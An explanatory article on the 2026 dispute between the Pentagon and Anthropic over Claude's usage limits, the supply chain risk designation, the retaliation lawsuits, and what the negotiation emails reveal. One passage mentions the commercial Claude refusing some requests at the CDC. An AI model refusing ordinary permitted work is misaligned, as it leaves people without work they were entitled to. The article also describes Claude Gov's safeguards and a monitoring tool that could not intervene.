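# What the Pentagon-Anthropic emails show about retaliation

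## The dispute, the designation and the two lawsuits

Anthropic is an American company that develops the AI model Claude. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, or the Department of War in the court papers) formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive government computer systems. This came after months of negotiation in which Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic sued, alleging that the Pentagon was punishing it for its public stand. On 30 June 2026 emails between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, entered the public court record. The emails matter because they may show why the Pentagon acted.

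### Claude Gov and the two limits

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers and supplied through other contractors' platforms. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company trained Claude Gov to handle classified material, which ordinary versions of Claude may refuse to work with.

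The Pentagon and Anthropic had a good relationship at first. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the undisputed history. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to integrate AI across the department.

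Anthropic restrains its commercial models in three ways. It trains the model to follow certain values, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity as it happens, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov kept the training, but its only monitoring tool could not intervene and recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see. The usage policy for Pentagon work was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, among other things, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

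These two limits were promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon was using the model. Training, however, shapes what the model will and will not do, and the D.C. Circuit put much weight on restrictions imposed that way in its opinion in the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Much of the later argument depends on whether one sees the dispute as being about the contract or the model.

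The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides started discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on a new term allowing it to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. On weapons, it said Claude was not reliable enough, given that a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that existing law did not account for what AI can do with enormous quantities of information about Americans. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

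On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write an "any lawful use" provision into every contract through which it buys AI services. The Pentagon had first made this demand of Anthropic before their public quarrel, and the order extended it to every vendor. This helps the Pentagon on the question of why it made the demand, but its motive for what it did after Anthropic refused is a separate question.

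### From the ultimatum to the lawsuits

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The argument also became public during those months. In January Amodei published a long essay that was partly about AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and on 12 February he gave the New York Times an interview on the same subject. Newspapers reported both sides' positions, citing unnamed sources, and Hegseth spoke publicly against AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

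On Tuesday 24 February, Amodei met Hegseth in Washington. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude as essential to national security. In a reply published on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and that the Pentagon may choose its contractors, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

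President Trump replied on 27 February at 3:47 p.m., a little over an hour before the deadline. In a Truth Social post, he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, though Anthropic itself was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. He called the decision final.

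The Pentagon completed the paperwork afterwards. On Monday 2 March Michael finished a four-page risk assessment (the Michael memo), the only analysis behind the designation that the California court later reviewed. On 3 March two senior officials sent Hegseth a joint recommendation, and he signed the formal determination the same day. Anthropic received notice on 4 March, when Michael was still writing to Amodei about contract terms. Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer gave all its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

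Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March over the designation and the sweeping bans that came with it. It did not ask a court in either case to make the Pentagon buy Claude, and it has conceded throughout that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

The two courts reached opposite results, both in their early orders and in their later rulings. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including retaliation, on 27 August. In Washington, the federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, declined on 8 April to suspend the designation before it, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear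 that case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought it likely, as of 20 November, that the court would agree.

### Why there are two cases

Hegseth made two designations at the same time, under different statutes. Each statute has its own definition of the risk, its own procedure and its own route to court.

The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (section 3252), goes back to a law that Congress passed in 2010 out of concern that a globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." a national security system, at any stage from design to maintenance, in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. National security systems include those used for intelligence, for commanding forces and in weapons.

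The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (section 4713), comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic's lawyers point out that Congress passed the act with the Russian software firm Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE in mind. But the section's definition does not mention foreigners or adversaries. It applies where "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" information technology that the government buys, to spy on it, disrupt it or otherwise manipulate how it works.

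| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the statute protects | National security systems | Information technology in general, including software and cloud services |
| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier beforehand | Not required by the statute | Required, with 30 days to reply, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
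| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Section 4713 covers "any person" where section 3252 covers only "an adversary", and the difference matters a great deal to a company based in San Francisco. To use section 3252, the Pentagon has to count an American supplier with security clearances as an adversary, a word that ordinarily suggests an enemy. Section 4713's list of acts also ends with "manipulate", which may well be broader than "subvert", the last verb in section 3252's list. But both lists begin with sabotage, and Anthropic argues from this that even section 4713 covers only covert and hostile acts, which would exclude an open disagreement about contract terms.

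The lawsuits are in different courts because the judicial review provision in *Title 41* of the U.S. Code gives the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over claims arising under section 4713 and bars almost every other form of review. A supplier therefore files a petition for review with the D.C. Circuit without going through a trial court first, as Anthropic (2026) did on 9 March. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) described this route the same day.

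Section 3252 has no equivalent channel for review, so Anthropic could challenge its designation under that section in an ordinary federal trial court, and it chose the one in its home district. The section restricts court review when the government limits disclosure of its determination, but an analysis in Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several independent ways round the restriction. The government ultimately filed its whole record on the public docket.

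The California case is also broader. It covers the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to all federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the section 4713 exclusion. A writer at Just Security objected early on that Hegseth's statements went far beyond what section 3252 authorises, and the government later conceded in court that no statute supported the ban on commercial dealings. The events behind the two cases overlapped, but the courts were judging different government actions, so a victory over one designation left the other in place.

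### The retaliation test

In both courts, Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had misread the statutes, skipped required steps and denied it a fair hearing. It also claimed First Amendment retaliation, and the emails are most relevant to that claim. The First Amendment protects speech from government punishment, including speech by companies and by people who do business with the state. An otherwise lawful action can become unlawful if officials take it because of what someone said.

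The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the test that governs in the western states. The plaintiff has to establish three things:

1. It engaged in activity that the Constitution protects, such as speech on a matter of public concern.
2. The government's action would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing to speak. It does not matter whether this particular plaintiff fell silent.
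3. The protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in the government's conduct. It need not have been the only one.

If the plaintiff succeeds on all three, the burden shifts to the government to show that it would have taken the same action even without any wish to retaliate. Proof that officials *could* have reached the same decision on lawful grounds is not enough. Nobody doubts that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude once Anthropic refused its terms, but to meet its burden it had to show that the refusal alone would have led to everything it did, including the designation.

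Courts sometimes apply a version of the test that is more favorable to the government when the speaker is a government contractor. Under *Pickering v. Board of Education*, a 1968 Supreme Court decision about a public employer, courts balance the speaker's interest against the government's interest in running its operations efficiently. The Supreme Court extended that approach to contractors in 1996. The government can win by showing that its legitimate interests outweigh the right to speak, but the plaintiff must still first prove that speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the government's action.

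In the California case, the government did not dispute the second element, that a designation Anthropic expected to cost it billions of dollars in revenue would deter most people from criticising the Pentagon. The government did dispute the first element, arguing that bargaining over a contract is not protected speech. This objection is strongest for the bare act of refusing a term and much weaker for an essay, an interview or a public statement about the military use of AI. The third element raises the question of which of Anthropic's acts the officials were responding to.

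It is hard to tell whether officials were reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. It announced that Anthropic would not accept the Pentagon's terms, and it criticised those terms before a national audience. The punishment came a day later. If officials were reacting to the refusal, the Pentagon has a reason that may be unrelated to speech, though the designation would still have to satisfy the statutes. If they were reacting to the criticism, the retaliation claim is nearly established. Neither the timing nor the severity of the response is enough to settle the question, though a response far out of proportion to the refusal suggests another motive.

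Officials seldom admit to retaliation, so courts infer motive from how soon the punishment followed the speech, whether officials voiced hostility to the speech, and whether their explanation is credible. If the stated reason isn't the real one, lawyers call it a pretext, which makes an unlawful motive easier to infer.

Emails written during the talks have a major advantage over declarations written for a judge, because the officials writing them were not yet defending a lawsuit. The emails can show what an official knew on a given date, what he was asking for, and whether he raised a particular worry, such as sabotage, when one would expect him to. Michael's emails carry more weight than another negotiator's would because he also wrote the risk assessment. If he described Anthropic differently to its chief executive and to Hegseth in the same week, the difference is evidence about whether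 he believed what he wrote in the assessment.

The emails also have important limits as evidence. A negotiator has reasons to be polite, sound optimistic and keep a threat in reserve, so a friendly tone may reflect tactics more than belief. The absence of a worry from the emails does not prove that nobody at the Pentagon had it, since officials may have discussed it among themselves. Most importantly, Michael did not make the decision. Hegseth signed the determination and Trump gave the order to the agencies, so Michael's correspondence with Amodei is at best indirect evidence of what Hegseth or Trump was thinking. An email sent after 3 March cannot have influenced the designation, which Hegseth had already signed, but it can still help show whether the stated reason was sincere.

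### The administrative record

Whether a court may consider an email depends partly on the kind of claim. When someone challenges a federal agency's decision as unreasonable or contrary to statute, the court normally considers only the administrative record, the file of documents that the agency certifies as the basis of its decision, and asks whether the evidence in that file permitted the decision. This prevents the agency from defending a poor decision with reasons it thought of later, and the challenger from relying on evidence the agency never had.

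This rule is a poor fit for a retaliation claim. The court must decide why the officials made the decision, rather than whether the record could support it, and a record the agency assembled itself is unlikely to contain proof of an improper motive. For this reason, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that its review of the constitutional claims was not limited to the record. It considered sworn statements from Anthropic's staff about the meeting of 24 February and about how Claude works. Even in ordinary claims against an agency, a court may admit outside material as technical background or where the challenger has made a showing of bad faith, which includes pretext.

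In Washington, it was less clear whether the court could look beyond the record. The review provision for section 4713 requires the government to file the record, which it defines as the information that the official "relied upon". Anthropic argued that Congress had not confined the D.C. Circuit to that file, because only one of the statutory grounds for striking down an exclusion refers to the record, whereas the law on designating foreign terrorist organisations expressly limits review to it. The judges had themselves asked both sides to address how Claude operates after delivery to the Pentagon.

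Most of the emails need no exception because the government included them in the record it certified in California. They take up roughly the first 46 pages, followed by Amodei's January essay, press coverage of the dispute and his New York Times interview. The presence of the essay and the interview in the record does not prove that either moved anyone to act, but it is slightly at odds with the department's position that speech played no part. Michael's email of 4 March, sent the day after Hegseth signed the designation, was not in the record. Anthropic submitted it separately, and Judge Lin admitted it as evidence of pretext.

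## What the emails say

Amodei and Michael's correspondence takes up the first 47 pages of the administrative record, and most of it is about the wording of a contract. Michael wanted a clause allowing all lawful uses of Claude, without conditions. Amodei would accept a similar clause if the contract kept the two limits. They argued about this from early December, and on 26 February, the day before Hegseth's deadline, Amodei was still objecting that the Pentagon's draft removed the limits.

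### How the emails became public

The emails came out through a court filing. Anthropic moved for summary judgment on 10 June 2026 and separately asked the court to complete the administrative record, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The government filed its own motion on 24 June. The record appears on the docket under two numbers, 210 and 233. A brief dated 26 June is number 225, so entry 233 is almost certainly the one that appeared late on Tuesday 30 June. The government compiled and certified the record itself, so there is little doubt that the emails are genuine.

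The Wall Street Journal was first to publish a selection of the messages, on the morning of 2 July, in *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026). That evening, *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) linked to a 346-page court document that anyone could download. That document is only part of the record. Judge Lin's ruling cites pages numbered above 1,500, many of them papers from other agencies that stopped using Claude on Trump's order.

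One of the emails, in which Michael wrote "we are very close here" on 4 March, was public well before June. Anthropic had attached it to an earlier filing, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted it on 26 March.

### December: two concerns and a telephone call

The correspondence begins on 4 December 2025 with Amodei stating his two concerns, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The two sides also met to negotiate that day. Michael later described the meeting in a sworn declaration, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the limits.

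*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) had reported what was probably the same conversation. In early December, Michael asked Amodei to suppose that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and that Anthropic's models could help to stop them. Amodei's answer outraged Michael.

Judge Lin describes the telephone proposal as an offer by Anthropic to permit exceptions to its own policy, which would make it a concession. But an official picturing missiles in flight could easily take it as a company asking for a say in the middle of a battle. By 2 March, it had become a claim in the Michael memo that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

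Amodei gives his reasons for the two limits on the first two pages of the record. Those pages may not belong to the December message, because the file does not seem to be strictly in date order. His email of 15 January is on pages 10 and 11, while pages 3 and 4 already discuss press coverage of the dispute. The first two pages are best read as his standing explanation, which hardly changed.

On surveillance, he repeated Anthropic's usual point that the law is outdated, writing that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible". He added that Anthropic feared Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". For instance, an analyst might ask about a foreign suspect and get back a file on the suspect's American relatives. The user would also consider this a malfunction, and a rule against unlawful use would not prevent it.

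The objection on weapons was about reliability, so a later model might be good enough to resolve it. The legal objection to surveillance would last until Congress changed the law, however good Claude became. The two limits were therefore not equally open to compromise, although both sides mostly argued about them together.

### January: the "revised POV" and the guardrails

The talks then stalled for weeks. Amodei fell ill in December, which Ramkumar and colleagues give as one cause of the delay, and the holidays followed. Michael wrote again on 14 January to say he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV".

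Dellinger takes this to mean that Michael hoped Anthropic was ready to give in. But "your revised POV" may just refer to a new statement of position that Michael was expecting from Anthropic, and Amodei did send a detailed one the next day. On either reading, Michael expected Anthropic's position to have changed.

Michael's position had hardened in the meantime. On 9 January Hegseth had ordered that "any lawful use" go into every AI contract, in a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Before then, Michael could perhaps have agreed to a special arrangement for one supplier, but now he would have needed Hegseth to make an exception to an order that was five days old. Michael could discuss how to phrase the clause, but he probably didn't have the authority to give Amodei what he was asking for, which partly explains why so much drafting achieved little.

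In his email of 15 January, Amodei explained Anthropic's proposed guardrails in detail, including the two limits. He wrote that Anthropic offered them with "tremendous respect and deference" for the Pentagon's expertise, and he denied that the company was second-guessing how the military runs its operations. He said the proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

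This is an engineering argument for the limits, based on the manufacturer's knowledge of where its product fails. Amodei made a more political argument in public that month. His January essay called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and applied them to democracies as well as their enemies. The two arguments are compatible, and Anthropic relied on both in its court evidence, stating that dropping the limits would also "contradict our deeply held values". But Michael could read the essay as well as the email, so he had some reason to think that better test results would not end the disagreement.

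Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions during the talks. Judge Lin treats this as undisputed but does not list the restrictions it gave up. The usage policy in force that January was already permissive, allowing some intelligence collection in addition to the work on foreign intelligence and cyber operations. The Pentagon's proposed clause would have removed every restriction, for the department and for its contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, a small part of its list, and in doing so also rejected the clause's underlying principle that a supplier should set no restrictions.

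Two smaller passages appear near the January email in the record. In one, Michael asks Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases". The government later relied on that sentence in court. The other is about the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which had been refusing some requests at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic's side reported that the problem was "now almost resolved". This reads as routine customer service, but the government's lawyers later brought up the incident repeatedly.

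### February: "just not workable"

On 4 February, almost three weeks after Amodei sent his guardrails, Michael rejected them. Dellinger quotes him calling them "just not workable". Michael warned that Anthropic had "one more chance" to agree with the Pentagon on principles that the lawyers could then turn into contract wording, or the two sides would part.

The only threat in this email is that the Pentagon would stop working with Anthropic if the company did not change its position. Any customer may do that, and Amodei had already said he would accept it. Judge Lin found no mention of a possible supply chain risk in the record from before the dispute reached the press. Hegseth raised it at the meeting on 24 February.

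Michael also dismissed the distinction Amodei had been trying to draw between kinds of weapon, writing that there was "no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive". The date of this remark is uncertain. Some accounts place it in the email of 4 February, but *Why The Anthropic Pentagon Emails Matter More Than You Think* (Taylor, 2026) dates it to 12 February, after Michael had met Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy. Taylor's article is a weak source, with no documents attached, but the later date fits the subject line of Amodei's next known email, "Re: Thank you for the meeting and next steps".

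According to Taylor, Michael gave the example of a drone that is built to shoot down incoming threats but that the military could easily use to attack. He also pointed to hypersonic missiles and stealth attacks, which may leave no time for a human to decide. The missile example, at least, matches what Albergotti reported from December.

Michael had a point. Navies have relied for decades on guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, because no sailor could react in time. If a contract allowed "defensive" autonomy, someone would also have to decide whether each system counted as defensive, and the answer could change with the mission. Amodei's reliability argument does not fit the distinction perfectly either, because a defensive system can also kill people by mistake, as when an interceptor takes an airliner for a missile.

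Still, the distinction between missile defense and attack was the most obvious place to compromise. If Anthropic was prepared to treat missile defense more leniently, as Amodei's use of the distinction suggests, the Pentagon could have secured missile defense, the case Michael had raised in December, and left the rest for later. By denying that the distinction existed, Michael left a choice between allowing all autonomous weapons and allowing none, which suited someone who wanted the clause without exceptions.

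Amodei replied to Michael at 10:27 p.m. on Sunday, 15 February, copying Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces the heading and opening of the email. Amodei thanked Michael and offered some clarifications, since part of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language".

The two men also disagreed about why they were stuck. Michael thought they needed to agree on principles first, and that the wording would follow. Amodei suspected, or said he did out of politeness, that the lawyers' drafts had obscured what Anthropic meant. Michael's explanation seems better, because the argument over surveillance shows that each side understood quite well by then what the other's clause would do.

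### Surveillance that is already legal

Amodei told Michael that allowing all lawful uses would not work for Anthropic because American law permits some domestic surveillance. Dellinger reports this between the exchange about weapons and the final objection of 26 February, so it probably comes from the email of 15 February or one sent around then.

The Pentagon publicly dismissed the worry. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said on 26 February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", Common Dreams reported. If such surveillance is illegal, the Pentagon's contract clause already imposed Anthropic's limit, because the clause allowed only lawful uses.

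The dispute depends on what counts as mass surveillance. In its public statement of the same day, Anthropic gave the example of data that the government buys. Companies collect and sell records of people's movements, web browsing and associations, and an agency can buy these records without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018 that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's past phone locations from the phone company. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Congress in 2021 that it did not read that ruling as covering data it buys.

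Labor used to limit what an agency could do with such purchases, because someone had to work out which phone belonged to whom and connect it with everything else. Anthropic argued that a capable AI model removes that obstacle because it can assemble scattered, "individually innocuous" data for very large numbers of people. Each purchase and each query may be lawful even though most people would call the result mass surveillance, so a clause that allows all lawful uses allows this too.

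According to Taylor, Amodei gave more detail in his emails, naming the bulk tracking of phones around sensitive sites, the purchase of commercial location data, and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Under Section 702, the government collects the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants and incidentally picks up some messages from Americans. Only the mention of purchased data has firm support elsewhere, in Anthropic's own statement. All three would illustrate the same point, since the law allows each at least in part.

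Anthropic did not object to spying as such. In its statement of 26 February, it supported using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions", and its usage policy already allowed much of that work. Some press accounts say Amodei wanted to rule out "domestic surveillance", but the limit in the contract was narrower. It covered mass surveillance of Americans, so an investigation of one suspected spy in Ohio would presumably have been acceptable.

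The Pentagon could have had a respectable reason to refuse an explicit ban even if it had no plan to do any of this. Its resistance still looks suspicious, because in that case a ban would have restricted it very little. But a ban on "mass surveillance" that goes beyond the law needs a definition, and a disagreement over the definition would have made Anthropic a party to decisions about intelligence work. Parnell made this objection when he said the department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions, as Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reported. He did not say what all lawful purposes would include. Hegseth's order to every vendor fits that objection, though it does not show that the Pentagon had no use for bought data.

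### "Noise" and the offer to leave

On pages 3 and 4 of the record, the two men discuss the ongoing newspaper coverage of the dispute. Both refer to "noise", and Amodei complains about public statements by "senior administration officials". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California takes the passage as evidence that the coverage worried both men.

This passage matters a good deal for the retaliation claim because it shows Michael and Amodei discussing publicity before the punishment. It also shows that both sides were talking to the press, and that Amodei minded officials' comments. "Noise" is a mild word, which people use for something they would like to ignore. The Michael memo, written at most three weeks after Amodei's 12 February interview with the New York Times, describes the company as "increasingly hostile" through the press. Either Michael's view of the coverage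 changed in those weeks, or he had been tactful with Amodei, or the memo needed a stronger word than he would have used himself.

Amodei offered to help the Pentagon change supplier (pages 2 and 29 of the record). He repeated the offer publicly on 26 February, promising to "enable a smooth transition to another provider" without disrupting military operations (quoted in Common Dreams).

The offer to help had value because the Pentagon was relying on Claude, and when it later decided to remove the model, it allowed about six months to do so. A supplier hoping to exploit that dependence would not have offered to help, or would have asked for something in return. The offer may not have reassured Michael much, though. Amodei was also telling him that Anthropic would rather lose the Pentagon's business than give up the two limits, which made "one more chance" a weak threat. If Anthropic was not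 afraid of losing the contract, an official who wanted it to yield needed a stronger threat.

### The last draft

The Pentagon sent Anthropic what officials called their "best and final offer" on the night of Wednesday 25 February, according to a CBS News report that Common Dreams cited. Hegseth had delivered his ultimatum in person the day before. On 26 February Amodei wrote to Michael that the department's proposed language seemed to "completely remove our redlines". He was very likely answering that offer, though the published accounts do not connect the two.

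It is hard to judge whether he was right, because Dellinger gives Amodei's reaction to the wording but not the wording itself. A clause can name both limits and still take away their effect, for example by adding that they apply only so far as existing law requires. If this clause did that, Amodei's description would be fair, though Michael could still have believed that he had offered something. Taylor reports that Amodei supposedly told his staff, in a memorandum after the break, that the Pentagon would have accepted Anthropic's terms if the company had deleted one phrase, about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". If so, the last disagreement was over precisely the kind of surveillance Amodei had been worrying about. But this is one side's account, from a memorandum in which Amodei was angry about much else, and it comes here from a poor source.

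Amodei privately rejected the draft and published his refusal of the demand on the same day. Drafting continued after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment. In his "very close" email of 4 March, Michael thanked Amodei for sending a new draft quickly.

The tone stayed polite throughout. Judge Lin calls the negotiations "staid and respectful" and says nobody disputes it, and "just not workable" is about as harsh as the quoted passages get. Reporters have tended to describe the exchange as tense, which is consistent with the judge's description, since two people can write courteously without reaching agreement.

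### What the emails leave out

Much of the negotiation took place in person. At least three meetings matter, one on 4 December, one before Amodei's email of 15 February, and one with Hegseth on 24 February. Michael described the first in a declaration he wrote more than three months later, for a lawsuit in which his own memo was being challenged. Heck, who attended the last, described it in another declaration. She says that Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" before he threatened the company. Neither remark appears in the emails, but the government has not disputed her account.

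The same gap affects two of the accusations in the Michael memo. The "approval role" goes back to the December meeting. The accusation that Anthropic had questioned the military's use of Claude during an operation goes back to a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, the legality of the operation, or something else. Amodei assured the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, but the evidence for this is also Heck's declaration. A reader who searched the 47 pages for either accusation and found nothing would learn very little about whether it was true.

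The government also chose the documents, and Anthropic evidently thought some were missing, since it asked the court to complete the record. Michael's email of 4 March shows how much the choice of a cutoff can matter. He hoped to sign, but a file that stopped just before that email would end with Amodei objecting to a draft.

The most serious omission is what officials wrote to each other. The correspondence is between Michael and Amodei, and does not include Michael's reports to Hegseth during the talks, if he wrote any, or Hegseth's exchanges with the White House before Trump's post. Agencies usually keep internal deliberations out of an administrative record, so the absence of such messages is normal and they may still exist. Without them, nobody outside the government can follow how the decision developed. The first document in the filed record in which a Pentagon official analyses Anthropic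 as a security risk is the Michael memo, which he dated three days after Hegseth had announced the decision.

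## The Pentagon's reading: refused terms and lost trust

The Pentagon's explanation of the designation begins with the terms Anthropic refused. According to the Pentagon, Anthropic supplied software for military operations and wanted a say in how the military conducted them, and its behavior during the talks convinced officials that they could no longer trust it. The Pentagon treats Amodei's public criticism only as evidence of the company's attitude. Michael gave this reasoning in his 2 March memo, and government lawyers developed it in a June brief, a later reply and a 30 July hearing.

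In an order of 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the section 4713 determination. The order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), ruled on an emergency motion before full briefing.

### The Michael memo

Michael wrote that Anthropic had gone from a "potentially manageable" problem in a business negotiation to an "unacceptable national security threat". He gave four reasons. Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the Pentagon more than the law does. It then demanded a role in approving operations. In the last weeks of the talks, it used them for its own publicity and became hostile in the press. During active military operations, its leaders questioned a use of Claude that the existing contract clearly permitted.

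All four concern Anthropic's conduct. Michael's memo also raised technical dangers, such as hidden backdoors, but by the summer the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, "trust" was the only remaining difference between Anthropic and other companies after that concession.

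The argument from trust deserves to be taken seriously. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, paraphrased the July hearing in live posts. James Harlow, for the Justice Department, contrasted Claude with a rifle, which the buyer can take apart to check that it matches the specification. Nobody can do that with a large AI model. The Pentagon can test how it answers, but each new version may contain restrictions that the developer has not disclosed. Harlow accepted that officials needed specific facts to justify losing trust in a supplier, and said the memo provided them. Anthropic's lead lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that every leading AI developer has the same privileged access to its models. If so, the case for distrusting Anthropic in particular depends entirely on what Anthropic did.

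Michael was an awkward choice to write the risk assessment. Pentagon rules require it to come from the under secretary for intelligence, and he was the under secretary for research and engineering. He said in a sworn declaration that his office had taken over assessments of AI suppliers after reorganisations in 2025, but Judge Lin saw no sign that the rule had changed. Michael knew more about Anthropic's conduct in the talks than an intelligence official would have, but he was also assessing a company that had just turned him down.

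The government told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had upheld the designation in the first week of June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). This shows that the department meant to keep the label, but it does not show what Hegseth believed when he signed it in March.

### Terms stricter than the law

Michael saw the two limits as a claim to authority over the military. He wrote that Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto" by restricting operations beyond what the law requires. He thought this was enough to meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk.

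Hegseth had made much the same complaint in person at the meeting on 24 February, when he told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. This account comes from Heck's declaration for Anthropic, so it is good evidence that Michael did not invent the complaint about control for the memo. The principle behind the complaint is also respectable, because voters can remove the politicians who direct the military but have no such power over a software company.

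Anthropic answered that the limits were old. Mongan found it hard to believe that terms the government had always known about could suddenly become a security risk on 27 February. Judge Lin similarly noted that the restrictions had been in place for two years, while the Pentagon granted Anthropic high-level clearances and consistently praised its work.

The Pentagon was still entitled to decide that terms it once accepted no longer suited it, especially when it planned to use Claude much more widely. That change in requirements was a reason to change supplier, but it did not turn an old contract clause into subversion. Judge Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts and hacks, and an openly stated contract term is neither.

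### The missile hypothetical and the "approval role"

The claim that Anthropic wanted to approve operations goes back to one conversation about missiles, and accounts of it conflict. In one account, which involves a hypersonic missile and a December meeting, people familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes an intercontinental ballistic missile and puts the meeting in January. In that report, a defense official summarized Amodei's reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out". Michael's declaration attributes the proposal only to Anthropic's "leadership".

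A spokesman for Anthropic called the story "patently false". He said every version of the contract the company proposed would have let Claude support missile defense. People familiar with the company's view told Albergotti that Anthropic had offered an explicit exemption. Amodei said again on 24 February that Claude could be used to automate missile defense.

Second-hand accounts often differ over dates and details, and all the officials' versions include a request to contact Anthropic, so Amodei or a colleague probably said something of the kind. But the wording matters. "We'd work it out" sounds like a casual assurance that Anthropic would not get in the way. Michael's 24 March declaration for the lawsuit says the Pentagon would have to call "to seek authorization", which sounds like a formal procedure.

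The contract drafts are better evidence than anyone's memory of the conversation. If they all allowed missile defense, no one would have needed to call. Judge Lin did not quote the drafts. She treated even Michael's version as an offer of exceptions, so she did not have to decide whose account was right.

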